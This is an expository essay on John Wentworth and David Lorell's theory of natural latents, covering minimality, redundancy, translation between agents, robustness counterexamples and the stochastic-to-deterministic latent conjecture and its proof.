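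The most recent results are somewhat more favourable. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found overlaps above 30% between vision and language models when the captions were clean and informative, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind. More capable language models also agreed more closely with vision models when the captions were detailed. These tests again used 1,024 pairs, so they do not answer the objection about larger collections. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers also disagree about what the networks would be converging on.

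These studies support a modest version of claim 1d, in which different networks learn many of the same broad categories but arrange the details differently. They provide less evidence about whether any mind would do so, because the networks all learned from photographs and text that people chose to produce.

The three sets of experiments provide even less evidence about minimal latents, because none of them computes what would make the observables independent or checks whether the networks contain it. The overlap score measures how a network arranges its information, which Wentworth's definition doesn't constrain, so two networks could both contain the minimal latent and still score close to zero. A high score wouldn't confirm the definition either. A photograph and its caption both show that there is a car, but usually only the photograph shows the car's pose. Any theory that says networks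 learn what their data have in common would therefore predict agreement about cars and disagreement about poses.

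## From minimal latents to natural latents

In the December post, Wentworth began with minimality and derived redundancy from it. A year later he and Lorell turned the argument around. In *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets two conditions. It must be a mediator, and no single observable may reveal anything about it that the others don't already reveal:

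I(Λ; Xi | X≠i) = 0 for every i

X≠i stands for all the observables except Xi. From these two conditions they prove that the latent is minimal.

This makes the definition much easier to use, because the two new conditions involve only the latent and the observables. Checking minimality directly would require comparing the latent with every possible mediator, including those nobody has thought of. Wentworth and Lorell describe the ideal concept of a dog as a pointer to "all and only" the information relevant to many dogs. Mediation ensures that the concept includes all of this information, because any shared fact it left out would still relate one dog to another. Redundancy excludes facts about a single dog, so the concept includes only what is relevant to many.

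Their standard example is two separate chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Given the temperature and pressure, the chunks are very nearly independent. Either chunk alone is enough to estimate both quantities precisely. By the minimality theorem, any other mediator must contain the temperature and pressure. For instance, the detailed motion of all the gas between the chunks is a mediator, so one can work out the temperature and pressure from it.

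The natural latent also contains any other redundant latent. This maximality theorem has no counterpart in the 2022 post. Either chunk is enough to determine whether the gas is above 50°C, for example, and so are the temperature and pressure. A natural latent is therefore both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent, and two natural latents over the same observables contain the same information about them.

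Minimality still implies both conditions, by the 2022 argument, so the old and new definitions agree when everything holds exactly. The new definition helps when the conditions hold only approximately. Each condition has an error measured in bits, and small errors in the conditions lead to small errors in the conclusions. The theory can therefore deal with finite systems, which the 2022 definition for large systems could not, though the error bound gets worse as the number of observables grows.

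The bias of a die is approximately a natural latent over many rolls. The exact proportion of each face among those rolls fails both conditions, even though it seems almost the same as the bias. Someone who knows the exact proportions and every roll but one can work out the missing roll, so the rolls are not independent given the proportions. Wentworth and Lorell warn that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from overlooking this difference.

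### Translation between two agents

In their September 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but use different latents. The agents need to agree only about two observables, X1 and X2, and each agent's latent has to make X1 and X2 independent only in that agent's own model.

The paper has a stricter version of redundancy, in which each observable must determine the latent by itself. The redundancy error is H(Λ | Xi), the uncertainty about the latent that remains once Xi is known. The theorem "Mediator Determines Redund" then has a simple approximate form. If Λ is a mediator with error ε_med, and R is a redundant latent with error at most ε_red for each observable, then

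H(R | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell prove this by manipulating diagrams, and *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms*, a LessWrong post, offers an alternative proof in the language of information theory. With entropies, two inequalities are enough:

H(R | Λ) ≤ I(R; X1 | Λ) + H(R | X1)

I(R; X1 | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(R | X2)

The first inequality splits the uncertainty about R into the part that knowing X1 would remove and the part that would remain. The second holds because X2 nearly determines R, so R can't share more information with X1 than X2 does, except for the uncertainty about R that remains once X2 is known. Adding the two inequalities gives the bound.

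The paper considers a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Carol flips it in two batches of 1,000. Let Λ be the bias and R the median of the first batch, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. The batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The first batch determines R, and the second usually has the same majority unless the coin is nearly fair. Averaged over the possible biases, the remaining uncertainty about R is 0.058 bits. As a rough check, 1,000 flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so R is in real doubt only for the 6% of coins within 0.03 of fair, where the uncertainty is about 1 bit.

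By the theorem, the bias determines the majority to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero here, so keeping them separate halves the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

If R is Alice's latent and Λ is Bob's, the bound guarantees that his latent nearly determines hers when hers is natural. The converse, that only a natural latent gives her this guarantee, assumes that her latent is a mediator. Without that assumption, she could choose a constant, which any latent determines but which explains nothing. The bound does not guarantee that her latent determines his, because his may contain a great deal that hers does not.

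This bears on the question behind *A Correspondence Theorem*. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the result to check whether a concept will survive a change of theory. People who want to communicate could also use words to refer to natural latents, though they would still have to work out which word refers to which latent.

The paper gives only an informal argument that minds use natural latents. The argument is that a system benefits from keeping only the smallest mediator when it predicts one thing from another through a narrow channel, and from tracking redundant information when its inputs are unreliable.

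### Two meanings of redundancy

In 2023 a latent was redundant if it could be recovered from all the observables but one, whichever one was left out, while in 2025 it had to be recoverable from each observable alone. These conditions are equivalent for two observables, but with three, a latent can be recoverable from any two even when a single observable gives no information about it.

In the earlier example, X1 and X2 are fair coin tosses and X3 records whether they match. The minimal latent is all 2 bits of the system, but no natural latent exists in the 2025 sense. Any two of the three variables are independent, so a latent that each one determines on its own can only be a constant, and a constant doesn't explain the dependence among the three.

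This does not contradict Wentworth and Lorell's theorem that Alice's latent must be natural, because they prove it for two observables. Their proof relies on Bob being free to use X1 as his latent. Here he can't, because X2 and X3 still determine each other once X1 is known, so X1 is not a mediator. Every mediator for the three bits contains all 2 bits of their information. Alice can therefore use those 2 bits as her latent and be sure of a translation, even though her latent isn't natural in the new sense. With three or more observables, an exact guarantee requires the older condition.

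The stricter condition is still useful because it gives much better approximations, as Wentworth explained in a comment under *Natural Latents: The Math*. The 2025 bound stays at ε_med + 2ε_red regardless of the number of observables, since the proof needs only two of them. But fewer latents meet the stricter condition. Any 999 of 1,000 die rolls give a good estimate of the die's bias, but a single roll does not. The 2025 paper still lists the 1,000 rolls as an example of redundancy, which fits only the older meaning, and then recommends treating them as two batches of 500. Similarly, nobody can learn what trees in general are like from a single tree, so the observables would have to be something like whole forests.

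### How small the errors can be

Larger batches do not make every error disappear. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives a rule that holds for any latent and any two observables, using the 2023 form of redundancy:

I(Λ; X1 | X2) + I(Λ; X2 | X1) = I(Λ; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2) + I(X1; X2 | Λ)

The left side is the sum of the two redundancy errors. The first two terms on the right measure how much more information the latent contains about the observables than they contain about each other, and the last term is the mediation error. An exact mediator usually has to contain more information than the observables share, and the excess is redundancy error.

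In the simple case of Carol's coin, the bias is an exact mediator between her two batches. For someone who has seen the first batch, the second doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate and so gives half a bit about the bias. This error stays at half a bit however long the batches are, because the second batch always doubles the data. The two batches of 1,000 share about 3.9 bits, and this grows by half a bit each time the batch length doubles, so the error becomes small compared with what the batches share.

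For pairs of measurements that follow a joint bell curve, the error of the best exact mediator rises to the same half-bit for each measurement as their correlation approaches 1. A latent can do better by leaving some of the correlation unexplained, and the best compromise has mediation and redundancy errors of about a fifth of a bit each. If the measurements are identical, the error drops to zero, because the measurement itself is then a natural latent.

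### Agents who make slightly different predictions

The translation theorem requires two agents to make exactly the same predictions, which no two real agents do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) gives a counterexample showing that agents who make nearly the same predictions need not have nearly the same natural latents.

A million random bits, X1, go into a channel, and a million bits, X2, come out. Alice is almost certain that the output is a copy of the input, but assigns probability 2^−50 to the two being unrelated. Bob's probabilities are reversed. Alice's natural latent is the million-bit message itself, while Bob's is empty, since his model has almost no dependence between X1 and X2 to explain. Each latent is natural in its owner's model to within about a billionth of a bit.

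However, the two models are only about 50 bits apart in KL divergence, the measure Wentworth and Lorell use. KL divergence is the average number of bits of evidence that an observation provides for the true model over the other. With a longer message and a smaller doubt, the difference between the latents can grow exponentially with the divergence, while both latents become arbitrarily accurate.

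Some commenters doubted that this was a defect. One argued that if neuroscientists had two competing theories of the brain, a short paper reporting a decisive experiment ought to change the concepts they use, even though it contains few bits. The same commenter suggested that a realistic agent would keep a separate latent and a probability for each of two incompatible hypotheses, rather than derive one latent from a blend of them. Another commenter was more worried, because alignment researchers had hoped that natural latents would identify which concept a person means.

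Wentworth and Lorell considered replacing the KL divergence but wanted to keep it for its links to information theory and thermodynamics. They also considered assuming a single true distribution that both agents try to learn. Their most developed remedy was to have both agents use a standard natural latent. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* had already described how to construct one by redrawing every observable at once, each from its distribution given the others, and using the new values as the latent. This resembles the earlier resampling definition, but with a single round instead of many.

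In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's standard latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent implies about the channel. In July 2024 Wentworth and Lorell extended this result to a general bound, which they called mediocre because it grows with the number of observables.

Fifty bits is small next to a million, but it is a large disagreement because Alice and Bob expect opposite things, and sending one message through the channel would show who was right. The example is better evidence against KL divergence as a measure of agreement than against shared concepts among people with similar experience. But it does mean that the translation theorem guarantees nothing when the agents' predictions match only approximately. Wentworth acknowledged in 2025 that this gap remained, though he said a version of the theory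 based on the lengths of computer programs avoids it.

### Can a latent always do without randomness?

The 2025 definition is also stricter than the 2023 one, under which a natural latent remains natural if one adds an unrelated coin toss to it. The 2025 definition rules this out because no observable determines the result of the toss. Wentworth and Lorell call latents that meet the 2023 definition stochastic and those that meet the 2025 definition deterministic. They adopted the deterministic kind in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) because it made the proofs shorter and the bounds better.

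Wentworth endorsed a commenter's example in which a mirror fogs up at about the same temperature at which a person gets goose pimples. Given the temperature, the mirror provides no further information about the skin, and given the mirror, the skin provides almost no further information about the temperature. The temperature is therefore approximately a stochastic natural latent, even though nobody can determine it from the mirror. Whether the temperature is on the foggy side of the threshold is also a natural latent, and a deterministic one.

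Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent with small errors exists, so does a deterministic one whose errors are larger by at most a modest factor. This is easy to prove when the errors are zero, because the block in the table of probabilities is then a deterministic natural latent. If the approximate version were false, the 2025 theory would apply to fewer situations than the 2023 one.

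In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof and said a factor of 2 or 3 would be fine. That August they announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with a factor of 9, and closed the bounty. In the proof, they first redrew the latent using only one of the observables, so that one redundancy condition held exactly. They then improved the latent until no error could shrink without another growing, and merged any values that gave the same predictions. Confident that they had lost no generality, they rewrote an earlier paper around deterministic latents, and this became the September paper.

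In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen recount that they set out to improve the factor and found a fatal flaw in the proof after about 20 hours. Redrawing the latent from one observable can increase its error without limit. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the step. The translation theorem still holds because it is about deterministic latents and doesn't use the conjecture.

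Harwood and Gillen still thought the conjecture was true. In numerical searches over pairs of binary observables, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. Searches over observables with three values found no higher ratio. They came close to a proof for binary observables whose two values are equally likely, but did not rule out a better stochastic latent far from the one they analysed. They guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle the conjecture within a year or two.

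It took seven months. On 11 August 2026 Lorell published a proof that he had produced with large language models over about a month and checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. For any two observables with finitely many values, and any latent Λ, there is a deterministic function D of the observables such that

I(X1; X2 | D) + H(D | X1) + H(D | X2) ≤ C × [I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(Λ; X1 | X2) + I(Λ; X2 | X1)]

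The constant C is the same for every distribution, and Lorell proved the result with C = 1771. Readers using AI models soon lowered C to 96, showed that it cannot be less than about 1.95, and extended the result to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

The theorem limits the sum of the errors. It can't be strengthened in one natural way, by requiring the deterministic latent D to explain at least as much of the relationship between X1 and X2 as the stochastic latent Λ does. Suppose X1 is a fair bit, X2 is a noisy copy of it, and Λ reveals X1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise reveals nothing. Λ explains 1% of the relationship, with 1% of the redundancy error it would have if it always revealed X1. A deterministic latent that explains any of the relationship has the full redundancy error, so D's redundancy error could be up to 100 times Λ's. Smaller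 probabilities make this ratio arbitrarily large.

The constant matters in practice. As a latent, the bias of Carol's coin has a total error of about 1 bit. With C = 96, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits, but even an empty latent has a total error of only 3.9 bits. If the true constant is close to 2, as the numerical searches suggest, some deterministic latent must have a total error of at most about 2 bits.
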